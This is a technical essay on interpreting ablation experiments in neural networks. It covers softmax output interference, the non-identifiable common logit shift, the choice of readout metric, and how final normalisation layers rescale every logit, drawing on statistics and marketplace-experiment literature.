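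Treating the outputs of one run of a network as units has precedents in the literature on interference, where the units sometimes all belong to one person. VanderWeele and colleagues describe an experiment in which 15 people received a different preparation of botulinum toxin on each side of the face, to find out which hurt less. Paul Rosenbaum analysed it with the people as groups and the sides of the face as units. In a brain-imaging study, a person saw a rapid series of randomised stimuli, and the units were moments in time for that person. The outputs of one run form a similar group. Because separate runs do not affect each other, interference is partial, as in Sobel's five cities.

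The weakness of this approach is that its treatments are artificial. A head adds one vector to the residual stream, and no part of that vector affects only John's logit. The assignment "cut the contribution to John and keep the rest" can be calculated from two lists of logits, but it may be impossible to produce by intervening inside the network.

### Power plants and zip codes

Applying treatments to components and measuring outputs is closer to what researchers physically do. Statisticians have studied experiments with this structure. *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference* (Zigler and Papadogeorgou, 2018) considers 473 American power plants, some of which install equipment that reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. The outcome is the number of hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease among older people in each of 23,458 zip codes. The power plants are intervention units, which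 receive treatments, and the zip codes are outcome units, on which researchers measure the results. The setting is called bipartite because it has these two kinds of unit.

The last column of the following table applies their notation to ablation, which Zigler and Papadogeorgou do not discuss.

| Notation | Air pollution | Ablation of attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| p_i, for i = 1 to P | Power plant i | Head i |
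| A_i | 1 if plant i installs the equipment, otherwise 0 | 1 if the researcher ablates head i, otherwise 0 |
| m_j, for j = 1 to M | Zip code j | Token j in the vocabulary |
| Y_j(a) | Admissions in zip code j when the plants follow treatment pattern a | Logit or probability of token j when the heads follow pattern a |
| t_ji | 1 if plant i can affect zip code j, otherwise 0 | 1 if ablating head i can affect output j, otherwise 0 |

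The pattern a has one entry per plant, so there are 2^P possible patterns. The entries t_ji form a matrix T with M rows and P columns, which Zigler and Papadogeorgou call the interference mapping. They replace the usual assumption of no interference with the weaker assumption that the outcome in a zip code depends only on the plants with a 1 in its row of T.

The effect of plant i on zip code j is

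Y_j(A_i = 1, a_(−i)) − Y_j(A_i = 0, a_(−i))

where a_(−i) is the pattern for all the other plants. There is one such effect for every pair of plant and zip code, which makes about 11 million. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 50,257 tokens, giving about 7 million pairs for each prompt. When a researcher ablates a single head, a_(−i) is all zeros, because every other head stays intact. The effect may be different if other heads are also missing, which is a matter of interaction between components.

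Zigler and Papadogeorgou point out that in this setting no outcome automatically has its own treatment. One option is to link each zip code to a single power plant of particular interest, such as the nearest one upwind. In most networks, no head or neuron has such an obvious link to a given token. The Sudoku network is an exception, since its final MLP has one or two neurons for each cell on the board.

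The matrix T also depends on whether the outcomes are measured before or after the softmax. In a network that contains both the promoter of A and the suppressor of B and C, if the outcomes are logits, A's row is (1, 0) and the rows of B and C are (0, 1). If the outcomes are probabilities, every entry is 1, because both components affect every probability, and T no longer shows which component acts on which output. In a real transformer, later layers and the final normalisation would turn many of the zeros into ones for logits too.

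The bipartite description is therefore accurate, but it does not solve the problem of the two names. A head that raises John's logit and a head that lowers Mary's both have a 1 in John's row. The power-plant study also lacks the competition that a softmax creates, because an admission from one zip code does not reduce admissions from another. It would if all the zip codes shared one hospital that was always full, since cleaner air in one place would then free beds for patients from elsewhere.

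### Is "interference" the wrong word?

A sceptic could say that prompts are the only proper units and that applying the word "interference" to outputs is a misuse. In a real ablation, nobody assigns treatments to individual outputs. The researcher either ablates the head or leaves it alone, and that choice affects the whole list of probabilities. The softmax only constrains the list to sum to 1, just as the hours of a day in the sleeping-pill trial must sum to 24.

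This seems right as a description of the experiment. The coupling between outputs does not bias the total effect on the probability of "John", and someone who reports only that number does not need a theory of interference.

But researchers usually want to make claims about one component and one class, such as "this head promotes John". A natural reading is that "John" would become less likely if the head stopped acting on John's logit but still acted on all the others. In the notation for outputs, that compares an assignment with a 1 only for John to all zeros, whereas the ablation compares all ones to all zeros. The two comparisons are guaranteed to agree only if the outputs do not interfere, so anyone who takes the ablation result as evidence for the claim implicitly assumes no interference. In the three-class example, the two comparisons give −0.069 and +0.219 for A.

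Mediation analysis, which splits an effect by the path it takes, could also distinguish between A's own logit and the rivals' logits, and it would give the same numbers. Stating what happens to the other logits matters more than the choice of term. The main reason to use the word "interference" is that researchers have studied a very similar form of competition under that name.

### Listings that compete for buyers

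Online marketplaces often test changes on some of their items and compare them with the rest. This comparison is difficult when buyers choose one item from many. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2026) gives the example of a discount on hotel A. Some people who would have booked hotel B now book A, so B seems to perform worse although its quality has not changed. Similarly, an output can lose probability even when its own logit stays the same.

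*Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) models a booking platform where each buyer books either one of the available listings or nothing. The softmax formula gives the probability of each choice, and in the numerical examples a listing's logit is a constant minus its price. To estimate the effect of raising every price, the platform raises the price of a random share of the listings and compares their sales or profits with those of the other listings.

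The comparison is biased because some buyers who would have paid the higher price switch to the cheaper listings. Johari and colleagues call this cannibalisation. It reduces sales in the treated group and increases them in the control group, so the gap between the groups exaggerates the loss of sales.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the sign. A platform has two equal groups of listings and no costs, and 100 buyers each choose one group or buy nothing. The exponentiated logits are 1 for buying nothing, 2 for a group priced at $20 and 1.213 for a group priced at $25.

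| Prices | Buyers paying $20 | Buyers paying $25 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups at $20 | 80.0 | 0 | $1,600 |
| Both groups at $25 | 0 | 70.8 | $1,770 |
| One group at each price | 47.5 | 28.8 | $949 at $20 and $720 at $25 |

Raising all prices would increase revenue by $170, but in the experiment the group at $25 earns about $230 less than the group at $20. A platform that followed this result would keep its prices low or even cut them.

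Johari and colleagues prove when this happens for small price changes. The current price must be below the most profitable one, and the bias from cannibalisation must be at least as large as the profit gained by raising the price. The example meets both conditions. Raising all prices by 1% from $20 would reduce sales by about 0.4%, so revenue would grow. If only one group's price rises by 1%, its sales fall about 2% below the other group's, so revenue appears to shrink. In their model, the estimated effect on sales alone cannot have the wrong sign, because a price rise does reduce sales and cannibalisation only makes the reduction look larger.

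In the model of the booking platform, the test always gives the wrong sign for profit over some range of prices, however scarce or plentiful the listings are. The range ends at the most profitable price, so a platform that charges slightly too little will get the wrong advice. Changing the share of listings treated does not help. Johari and colleagues also used published estimates for Airbnb in ten American cities and found that the test could give the wrong sign in all of them when the platform randomises listings. They had no data on how readily buyers switch between treated and untreated listings, so they considered a plausible range. Their result shows only that reversals could easily occur on Airbnb.

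An estimated effect did have the wrong sign in a test on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a new algorithm for choosing which promoted video a viewer sees. Half of the creators were assigned to the new algorithm, but their videos received 56% of the exposures. As a benchmark, the study also ran the new algorithm alone in one separate population of creators and viewers, and the old algorithm alone in another. For one outcome, the ordinary comparison of treated and untreated creators showed a significant improvement, while the benchmark showed a significant decline. Some of the bias arose because the treated videos also reached different kinds of viewers, an effect with no obvious counterpart in a softmax over one network's outputs.

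The marketplace problem is in one respect the reverse of the ablation problem. A platform wants to know the effect of treating every listing but treats only some of them in its experiment, whereas a researcher wants to know the effect of treating one output but the ablation treats them all at once. In both cases the softmax moves choices or probability between the options, so the observed effect can have the opposite sign to the effect of interest.

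The analogy fails in that a network can be rerun on the same prompt under a different treatment. Holtz and Aral (2020) note in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* that researchers can never observe both outcomes at once in a market, which makes bias hard to avoid without drawbacks. The paper cites a study of an email campaign on eBay in which ignoring interference roughly doubled the estimated effect. In the paper's simulations of Airbnb in Miami, giving the same treatment to whole clusters of similar listings removed up to 62% of the bias but raised the estimate's root mean squared error by up to 75%.

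For a network, two runs on the same prompt give both sets of logits, from which we can calculate the probabilities under every mixed assignment without sampling error. The softmax formula is also more reliable here than in a marketplace, because a network that ends in a softmax uses it to calculate the probabilities. In a marketplace it is an assumption about how people choose, and it can be wrong, as in the example of the red and blue buses.

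## Which effects on a single output can be identified?

The output probabilities of the intact and ablated networks determine how much each logit changed relative to the others, but not how much any single logit changed. Supporting a claim such as "this head raises John's logit" therefore requires either the logits themselves or an assumption about which logits the ablation did not change.

### What the probabilities determine

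Adding the same number t to every logit multiplies every exponentiated logit by e^t, and this factor cancels when the softmax divides by their sum:

exp(z_k + t) / Σ_m exp(z_m + t) = e^t exp(z_k) / (e^t Σ_m exp(z_m)) = exp(z_k) / Σ_m exp(z_m)

This property is called shift invariance, and adding the same number to every logit is the only change that leaves every probability the same. If S is the sum of the exponentiated logits, then z_k = log p_k + log S. If another list of logits z*, with sum S*, gives the same probabilities, then z*_k − z_k = log S* − log S. The right-hand side does not depend on k, so the two lists differ by the same number in every position.

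For an ablation, write Δ for the ablated value minus the intact value. Then

Δz_k = Δlog p_k + Δlog S

The probabilities give Δlog p_k but not Δlog S. Subtracting the equation for output m from the equation for output k removes the unknown term:

Δz_k − Δz_m = Δlog p_k − Δlog p_m

So the probabilities identify the change in every logit contrast. With K outputs there are K logit changes and one free constant, which leaves K − 1 independent contrasts. Comparing each of the other outputs with output 1 gives one such set, and any remaining contrast is a difference between two of these. If "John" and "Mary" are the only possible answers, there is one contrast, and the probabilities show only that John's logit fell by one relative to Mary's.

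*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) describes this problem as classical in the statistics of multinomial logit models, where standard conventions remove the free constant. A common one sets all the coefficients of one class, the reference class, to zero, as in the regression on young men, where each coefficient was relative to school. The choice of reference class does not affect the predictions, but it can affect other quantities calculated from the weights. The measure examined in the paper changed by a factor of two on average under ordinary reference-class conventions.

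### Why the split between own logit and rivals is not identified

The change in an output's log-odds is Δz_k − ΔR_k, the change in its own logit minus the change in its rival log-sum. This split does not separate a component's effect on the output from spillover, because adding t to every ablated logit changes both terms but not their difference. Δz_k rises by t, and so does ΔR_k, because every term inside the rival log-sum grows by the same factor.

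Take the component that promotes class A, whose ablation lowers A's log-odds by 2.

| Number added to every ablated logit | Change in A's logit | Change in A's rival log-sum | Change in A's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 | −2 |

All five rows give the same probabilities for A, B and C. In the row that adds 0, the component promotes A, and in the row that adds 2, it suppresses B and C. In the row that adds 3, it lowers A's logit, so ablating it raises that logit. The log-odds change of −2 is identified, but not how it divides between A and its rivals.

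The own-treatment effect, measured by cutting a component's contribution to one logit and keeping the rest, has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the component adds 1 to A's logit, 3 to B's and nothing to C's, and cutting only the contribution to A changes A's probability by −0.069. In a second network, the component adds −1, 1 and −2 instead. Each contribution is lower by 2, so the two networks give the same probabilities as each other, whether the component is intact or ablated. But cutting only the contribution to A in the second network raises A's probability from 0.114 to 0.259, an effect of +0.145. The own-treatment effect is exact once the logits are known, but two networks that behave the same way can have own-treatment effects of opposite sign.

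### Networks that behave alike and have different logits

Researchers who study input attribution, which measures how much each part of an input contributes to an output, have examined the free constant in detail. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) consider saliency maps that use the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels. Adding the same function g of the image to every logit does not change the predictions, the training loss, or the gradient of the loss. But it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Since g can be any function, a saliency map can show any pattern while the classifier's predictions stay the same.

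Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered the image classifier VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the regions that matter for a class. Grad-CAM highlighted the top left corner when its target was the logit, whether the picture contained a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. It produced the same maps as before the alteration when its target was the probability.

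Neither of these papers studies the ablation of an internal component, but Lerma and Lucas say that the argument extends easily to methods based on finite differences, and an ablation is a finite difference. Suppose a unit in that corner has an activation of a. Zeroing it in the altered VGG19 lowers every logit by 10a, in addition to any effect it has in the original. A researcher who reads only one class's logit would conclude that the unit strongly supports that class, whichever class it was.

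In a transformer, the alteration needs no extra connection. The network multiplies its final vector h by an output matrix with one row per token. Adding the same vector c to every row adds c·h to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This holds for any prompt and any ablated component, so experiments that measure only probabilities cannot distinguish the altered network from the original. But if an ablation changes h to h′, the alteration adds c·(h′ − h) to the ablation's effect on each logit. By choosing c, we can make the effect of a given ablation on John's logit equal to any number we like.

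Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two networks with a linear output layer give the same softmax probabilities on every input, then, under mild conditions, an invertible linear map connects their final vectors. The matching map connects the rows of their output matrices, up to one vector added to every row. Fixing the final vectors removes the linear map, but the same vector can still be added to every row without changing the probabilities.

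### Removing the common shift

The oldest remedy is a convention for centering each unit's weights to the classes. It comes from *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepLIFT, a method that scores a unit by comparing its activation with a reference value. A unit with the same weight to every class contributes nothing to the probabilities, because its term cancels in the softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract each unit's average weight across all classes from each of its weights, so that such a unit scores zero.

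They could have scored each unit by its contribution to the probability, which a common shift doesn't change. They avoided this because probabilities can't exceed 1. In their example, an output is the sigmoid of the sum of two inputs. An input of 100 on its own receives a score of 0.5, since it raises the output from 0.5 to 1. If both inputs are 100, each receives only 0.25, although each still contributes 100 before the sigmoid.

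A centred logit is a logit minus the average of all the logits. The probabilities identify it, because z_k minus the average logit equals log p_k minus the average log-probability. Many interpretability tools now use centred logits. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) centre the output matrix in this way before calculating how much each transformer component contributes to a token. They say that centring makes the score measure how much the component raises the token's probability.

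This approximation is good in some cases and wrong in others, because the change in a probability depends on an average of the logit changes weighted by probability, whereas centring gives every token the same weight. The sign of the centred effect can therefore depend on tokens that the network would almost never choose. With three classes, ablating the earlier component that adds 1 to A's logit and 3 to B's changes A's centred logit by −1 + 4/3 = +0.33. If there are 997 more tokens, all with almost no probability and unaffected by the component, the change becomes −1 + 4/1000 = −0.996, although A's probability still rises from 0.114 to 0.333.

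Explicit contrasts avoid this difficulty. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, work with heatmaps that divide a class's logit exactly among the regions of an image. They prove that adding any one map M to the heatmaps of all the classes leaves the prediction unchanged. They therefore subtract the heatmap of one class from that of another, which cancels M, and they call the result a ContrastiveCAM. The full set of contrasts for class k also determines its probability:

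p_k = 1 / Σ_m exp(−(z_k − z_m))

Setpal and Liu wanted this because they train classifiers to ignore the background of a photograph by penalising the part of the heatmap that falls outside the object. With ordinary heatmaps, a network could reduce the penalty by shifting all its maps together, without relying any less on the background.

They also define a single map per class, which subtracts the average over all the classes. This map also removes the common shift but does not determine the probability. For example, class A has a centred logit of 1 both when the three logits are (1, −0.5, −0.5) and when they are (1, 2, −3), but its probability is 0.69 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Explaining a probability requires all K − 1 contrasts, or at least those with rivals that have substantial probability.

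### The logits are there to be read

An interpretability researcher might reply that none of this matters in practice, because anyone who can ablate a head can also read the logits and multiply the head's output by John's row of the output matrix. The weights are facts about the network under study, even if a different network may behave in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about hidden layers. A change of coordinates can preserve a network's behaviour only if someone also modifies the next layer's weights, so no intervention on a frozen model can produce such a change.

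This reply is correct as far as it goes, since the total effect on John's logit is as well defined as the total effect on John's probability. The effect on the logit does depend on the parameterisation, meaning the particular weights a network uses to carry out its computation, but that alone is not a sufficient objection. A neuron's activation also depends on the parameterisation, and banning such quantities would rule out much of the field.

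But later layers use a neuron's activation, whereas the softmax, which is the last step, discards the common shift. A change in John's logit may consist partly or wholly of this discarded shift. Lee and Kondor make a similar argument about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations. They argue that fixing a particular set of weights does not make its coordinates part of the information that the network represents.

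Training does little to determine the shift. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to logit k is p_k − 1 for the correct token and p_k for any other, and these derivatives add up to zero. The gradient for each row of the output matrix is the derivative for that row's logit multiplied by h, so plain gradient descent leaves the average row at its initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls the average row towards zero, which is a modest argument for the centred convention. There are exceptions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input tokens and output scores, so its average row also receives gradients from the input side. Some developers also add a penalty that keeps log S small.

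The shift may also be informative. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret a logit as an unnormalised log-density, roughly a measure of how typical the image is for its class. They suggest this is why logit gradients usually look sensible even though they could be arbitrary. To test the idea, they trained networks so that this implicit density was closer to that of real images, and the gradients became more informative. A fall in every logit after an ablation might similarly indicate that the network is in an unfamiliar state, but that would not be evidence about John.

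A researcher can establish that ablating a head lowers John's logit by 2 by reading the logits. This is a claim about the network's parameterisation, and it need not hold in another network that gives the same probabilities under the same ablations. The claim that the ablation lowers John's logit by 2 relative to Mary's is about behaviour, so it holds in every such network. Whether a head raises John's logit or lowers all the others equally is therefore a question about the parameterisation only.

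Joshi and colleagues discuss a proposal to define interpretability by this kind of test. If an explanation changes when one internal description replaces another that produces the same behaviour, the change comes from the interpreter's choice of description. They object that the proposal does not specify how a violation leads to a concrete failure of an interpretability method. The common shift has led to at least one such failure, in which the altered VGG19's heatmaps pointed to an irrelevant corner.

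With a large vocabulary, it is reasonable to choose among the equivalent descriptions by assuming that a component does not affect most tokens. A head that adds 2 to John's logit behaves exactly like one that subtracts 2 from the logits of the other 50,256 tokens, and the assumption selects the first description, which is much simpler. Under this assumption, the median change across the vocabulary estimates the common shift, and subtracting it from Δz_k recovers the component's own effect on output k. In the example with 1,000 tokens, this correctly gives −1 for A. With only three classes, it wrongly gives 0, because the component acts on two of the three and the median change is itself −1. The assumption also fails for neurons that raise one part of the vocabulary and lower the rest.

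### What each readout registers

The readout is the quantity in which a researcher expresses an ablation's effect. The table compares six common ones for a target output k.

| Readout | What its change identifies | What spills into it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | The effect on k's logit in this parameterisation | A shift common to all logits | Changes to the rivals alone |
| Centred logit | The effect on k relative to the plain average of all outputs | Every other logit, with equal weight however improbable the token | Which rivals changed, and how probable they are |
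| Logit contrast | The effect on k relative to one named rival | The rival's logit | Equal changes to both, and everything about other outputs |
| Log-probability | The relative change in k's probability | Every logit, weighted by probability | Further gains once k is nearly certain |
| Probability | The absolute change in k's probability | Every logit, weighted by probability | Losses near 0 and gains near 1 |
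| Accuracy | Whether k stays on top | The strongest rival's logit | Any change that leaves the same output on top |

Only the raw logit requires access to the logits. The other five measures depend only on the probabilities, so they cannot distinguish a component that raises A's logit from one that lowers the logits of all A's rivals by the same amount. Even if all five agree, they do not show which logits the component acts on.

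Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly at the last token of the subject, as earlier work had proposed, and found that the answer depended on the metric. They used pairs of prompts about facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". In each run they gave the network one prompt and inserted activations from the other, five neighbouring MLPs at a time, at one token position.

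| How they altered the prompt | Effect at the last subject token divided by effect at the middle subject tokens, by probability | The same ratio by logit contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token has by far the largest effect when effects are measured by probability. When they are measured by logit contrast, its lead is small, and with noise the middle tokens have a larger effect. A likely reason is that probability depends exponentially on the logits, which magnifies the effect of the patches that come closest to making the right answer the most likely one.

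Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that reduce its performance on indirect object identification, and Zhang and Nanda looked for them by patching. In the altered prompt, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022, which fell short of their detection threshold of −0.027, while the logit contrast detected both heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.0005, and only the logit contrast could still detect the heads.

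They also recommend the logit contrast because it cancels the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names, which is not specific to the task. This helps if the research question is how the network chooses between John and Mary, but it would hide the head from someone who wants to know why the network outputs a name at all.

A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda advised researchers to calculate several metrics and to trust the logit contrast most when the metrics disagree. They showed how the metrics differ by patching GPT-2 medium one layer after another. The rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15, when its logit overtook others. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit contrast appeared as a jump in probability. After that, the log-probability hardly moved, although the contrast could still grow. They called the raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" because its baseline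 is arbitrary, but said it tends to work in practice, especially if the logits have a mean of zero.

They also warn that their preferred metric can give a false positive. When the patching goes in the other direction, the altered run often starts with a high logit for the wrong answer. Suppose the wrong name has a logit of 6 and the right one 2. A patch that only damages the network, bringing both to 0, improves the contrast from −4 to 0 without restoring any knowledge of the right answer. They suggest checking the logits or log-probabilities of the individual answers. This is sound advice, but the individual logits include any common shift, and the individual log-probabilities include spillover from all the other tokens.

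More recent work compares readouts in newer models, and several of the disagreements between readouts follow from the table. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports two combinations of model and task in which ablating a circuit shrank the logit contrast but left accuracy essentially unchanged. One was indirect object identification in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The right answer still ranked first, but by a smaller margin, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect. The paper recommends reporting both logit contrast and accuracy.

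Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used both logits and probabilities to study how language models answer multiple-choice questions. Logits can reveal that a component pushes an answer letter below the average token, which probabilities would hide because both tokens would be near zero after the softmax. Probabilities separate changes specific to the answer letters from changes that affect the whole vocabulary. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) warns that its attribution method, which stops at the target's logit, misses suppressive mechanisms. An ablation measured by the target's raw logit would still detect a head that lowers that logit, but not one that lowers only a rival's.

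Matching raw logits can also be too strict a criterion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits that provably reproduce a network's output, and repeats the search under several definitions of "reproduce". One definition requires the circuit to preserve half of the top class's lead over the second. Another requires that no logit differ from the network's by more than 4. A circuit whose logits were all 5 higher than the network's would fail that test even though it would produce exactly the same probabilities.

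Different readouts sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) looked for the components that make a language model follow instructions. It measured each component's effect by the change in the whole output distribution and, separately, by similarity to an internal vector. Nearly the same heads and neurons stood out on both measures. The similarity measure doesn't pass through the softmax, so this agreement is better evidence than agreement between two measures computed from the same probabilities.

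### A large fall in a logit and a small rise in loss

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports the sharpest recent disagreement between effects on the loss and effects on a target's logit. Xu ablated groups of attention heads and compared the damage with that from five random groups of the same size. For one group in the language model Pythia 1B, the rise in loss was 1.95 standard deviations above the random groups, while the target's logit was 52.5 standard deviations below them. Xu attributes the gap to redundancy, in which later parts of the network partly reconstruct what the ablated heads had supplied, limiting the rise in loss even though the logit falls sharply.

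This explanation is incomplete. The loss is −log p for the correct token, which equals log S minus that token's logit, where S is the sum of the exponentiated logits. Later layers compensate before the network calculates any logits, so if they restored support for the correct token, its logit would recover along with the loss. The logit can fall a lot while the loss rises only a little if log S also falls, which happens when the leading logits go down together. Either later layers lowered the competing tokens' logits, or the ablation shifted the logits of much of the vocabulary together. The standard deviations are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, or even to confirm that the logit fell much further than the loss rose, because each describes the spread of only five random groups. The median logit change across the vocabulary would help distinguish the two possibilities.

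Xu gives average values for another model, OLMo 1B, on an artificial pattern-completion task. We can calculate the change in log S from these averages.

| Ablated heads in the first layer | Change in loss | Change in the target's logit | Change in log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | +1.853 | −1.572 | +0.281 |
| All sixteen heads | +1.776 | −1.077 | +0.699 |

Removing five heads does about as much damage as removing all sixteen when measured by the loss, but almost 50% more when measured by the target's logit. Xu concludes that the target's logit and accuracy are more reliable than the loss. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend nearly the opposite for tests that delete pixels. They say the researcher should always report the change in probability or accuracy and not rely on logits alone. Their advice is better supported for claims about behaviour, since adding the same amount to every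 logit does not change the loss. Xu's preference is defensible for claims about the parameterisation if the researcher also reports how the other logits changed.

### Metric sufficiency

The right readout depends on the claim, so the link between the two is an assumption a paper can state. Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching. The components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric must reflect the causal property of interest. They call the last assumption metric sufficiency.

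Researchers seldom state any of them. Like the audit of ten papers described earlier, Lin and Liu's follow-up on thirty found none with a section on identification assumptions. Two people coded the thirty independently and agreed on this, but they worked from abstracts, which can hardly show whether the body of a paper contains such a section. The smaller audit is better evidence because it included searches of the main text. In the larger sample, the coders agreed on whether a paper discussed its assumptions informally for only 57% of the papers. Between 19 and 26 of the thirty papers used a measure of success in place of an argument for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved such disagreements.

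Output coupling makes metric sufficiency a specific assumption for each metric, although Lin and Liu do not discuss the softmax. To infer from a fall in John's log-odds that a head supports John's own logit, a researcher must assume that ablating the head did not raise the rival log-sum by as much as the log-odds fell. To infer the same from a fall in John's raw logit, the researcher must assume either that the shift common to all the logits was small or that the argument needs only a claim about this parameterisation. With a logit contrast, the researcher must assume that Mary's logit did not change. The researcher can check each assumption by printing all the logits from both runs.

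Even Lin and Liu's example of good practice omits this check. They sketch how the original study of indirect object identification could have disclosed its assumptions, including that the logit contrast captures the essence of the behaviour. They call for tests of the assumptions about pathways and parallel circuits, but not of the assumption about the metric.

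## How do normalisation layers spread one component's effect over every output?

When Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated a neuron that promotes one cell of a Sudoku board, the logit of a forced move in another cell rose by 0.66, and the network's weights explained only about 0.1 of that. The final normalisation layer can explain the rest, because it divides everything in the residual stream by a single number, which changes when any component changes. The softmax comes after the logits, so it cannot have contributed to the rise.

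### One divisor for every component

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which turns a vector h with d entries into

LayerNorm(h) = γ (h − μ) / σ + β, where σ = √((1/d) Σ_i (h_i − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the average of the entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned values, one for each entry. The Llama models use RMSNorm, which leaves out μ and β and divides by the root mean square, √((1/d) Σ_i h_i² + ε). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that researchers can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring weight matrices. If c_1, c_2 and so on are the vectors that components add to the residual stream, and w_k is the output matrix's row for token k, then apart from a fixed bias

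z_k = (w_k·c_1 + w_k·c_2 + …) / σ

Ablating a component changes its own contribution to the logits and also changes the normalisation factor σ, which rescales every other component's contribution to every logit. If "acting on" an output means changing its logit, then nearly every component acts on every output in a network with a final normalisation layer.

It is more useful to separate what a component writes from the rescaling it causes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give an exact formula for a component that has nothing after it except the final normalisation. With σ′ as the divisor after the ablation,

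Δz_k = (σ/σ′ − 1) z_k + (σ/σ′) ΔD_k

D_k is the component's own contribution to logit k, calculated with the intact divisor. The first term is spillover because it rescales the whole existing logit, regardless of what the component wrote.

A two-dimensional example shows how large this effect can be. It uses RMSNorm because LayerNorm reduces any two different numbers to plus and minus 1. The residual stream is (7, 7), so the divisor is 7 and the normalised vector is (1, 1). The logit of "John" is 3 times the first entry of the normalised vector, the logit of "Mary" equals the first entry, and the logit of "them" is twice the second. One head adds (0, 6) to the stream, which contributes nothing to either name. Zero-ablating the head leaves (7, 1), with a divisor of √((49 + 1)/2) = 5.

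| | Divisor | Logits of "John", "Mary", "them" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 |
| Head ablated | 5 | 4.2, 1.4, 0.4 | 0.923, 0.056, 0.021 |
| Head ablated, divisor kept at 7 | 7 | 3, 1, 0.29 | 0.832, 0.113, 0.055 |

In the last row, the outputs affect each other only through the softmax, and "Mary" gains probability because "them" loses some. In the real ablation, the smaller divisor also multiplies both names' logits by 7/5, and "Mary" loses probability.

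*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes normalisation as a zero-sum dynamic, in which enlarging one component scales down all the others and ablating it scales them up. Ablation usually has this effect because deleting a component's vector c shortens the residual stream. But if c points strongly enough against the sum of the other components (their dot product is below −|c|²/2), deleting it lengthens the stream and scales the others down.

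Rushing and Nanda measured whether the divisor rose or fell when they ablated one head in the last layers of Pythia-160M, a head they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer, the divisor fell in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. They attribute this to the fact that the head's output on such tokens points in the same direction as the outputs of other components, whereas the replacement does not.

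Zero-ablating another head, in the final attention layer, could raise the correct token's logit even where the head's own contribution to that logit was positive. Attention and MLP run side by side in each Pythia layer, so only the final normalisation comes after this head, and its rescaling is the only possible cause. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for 30% of the compensation that hides heads' direct effects. The rest comes from later components.

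A small change in the divisor matters because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing it makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.3 and the loss of the head's contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The logits in this calculation must be centred, as they are in Rushing and Nanda's work. If the raw logits were all near −100, the same ratio would lower them all by about 2, and a shift common to every logit has no effect on the probabilities.

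### Why a logit contrast does not remove the rescaling

A logit contrast cancels a number added to both logits, but a factor that multiplies both logits also multiplies the contrast:

a·z_John − a·z_Mary = a (z_John − z_Mary)

In the example, ablating the head raises the contrast between "John" and "Mary" from 2 to 2.8. A researcher who relied on the contrast would conclude that the head favours Mary over John, although the head's output is orthogonal to both names' rows of the output matrix.

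Unlike a common shift, a common rescaling changes the probabilities, in the same way as the temperature setting that makes a chatbot's answers more or less varied. It is therefore a real effect on behaviour, though not one specific to any token. By the small-change rule for the softmax, multiplying every logit by 1 + δ changes the probability of output k by about

δ p_k (z_k − Σ_m p_m z_m)

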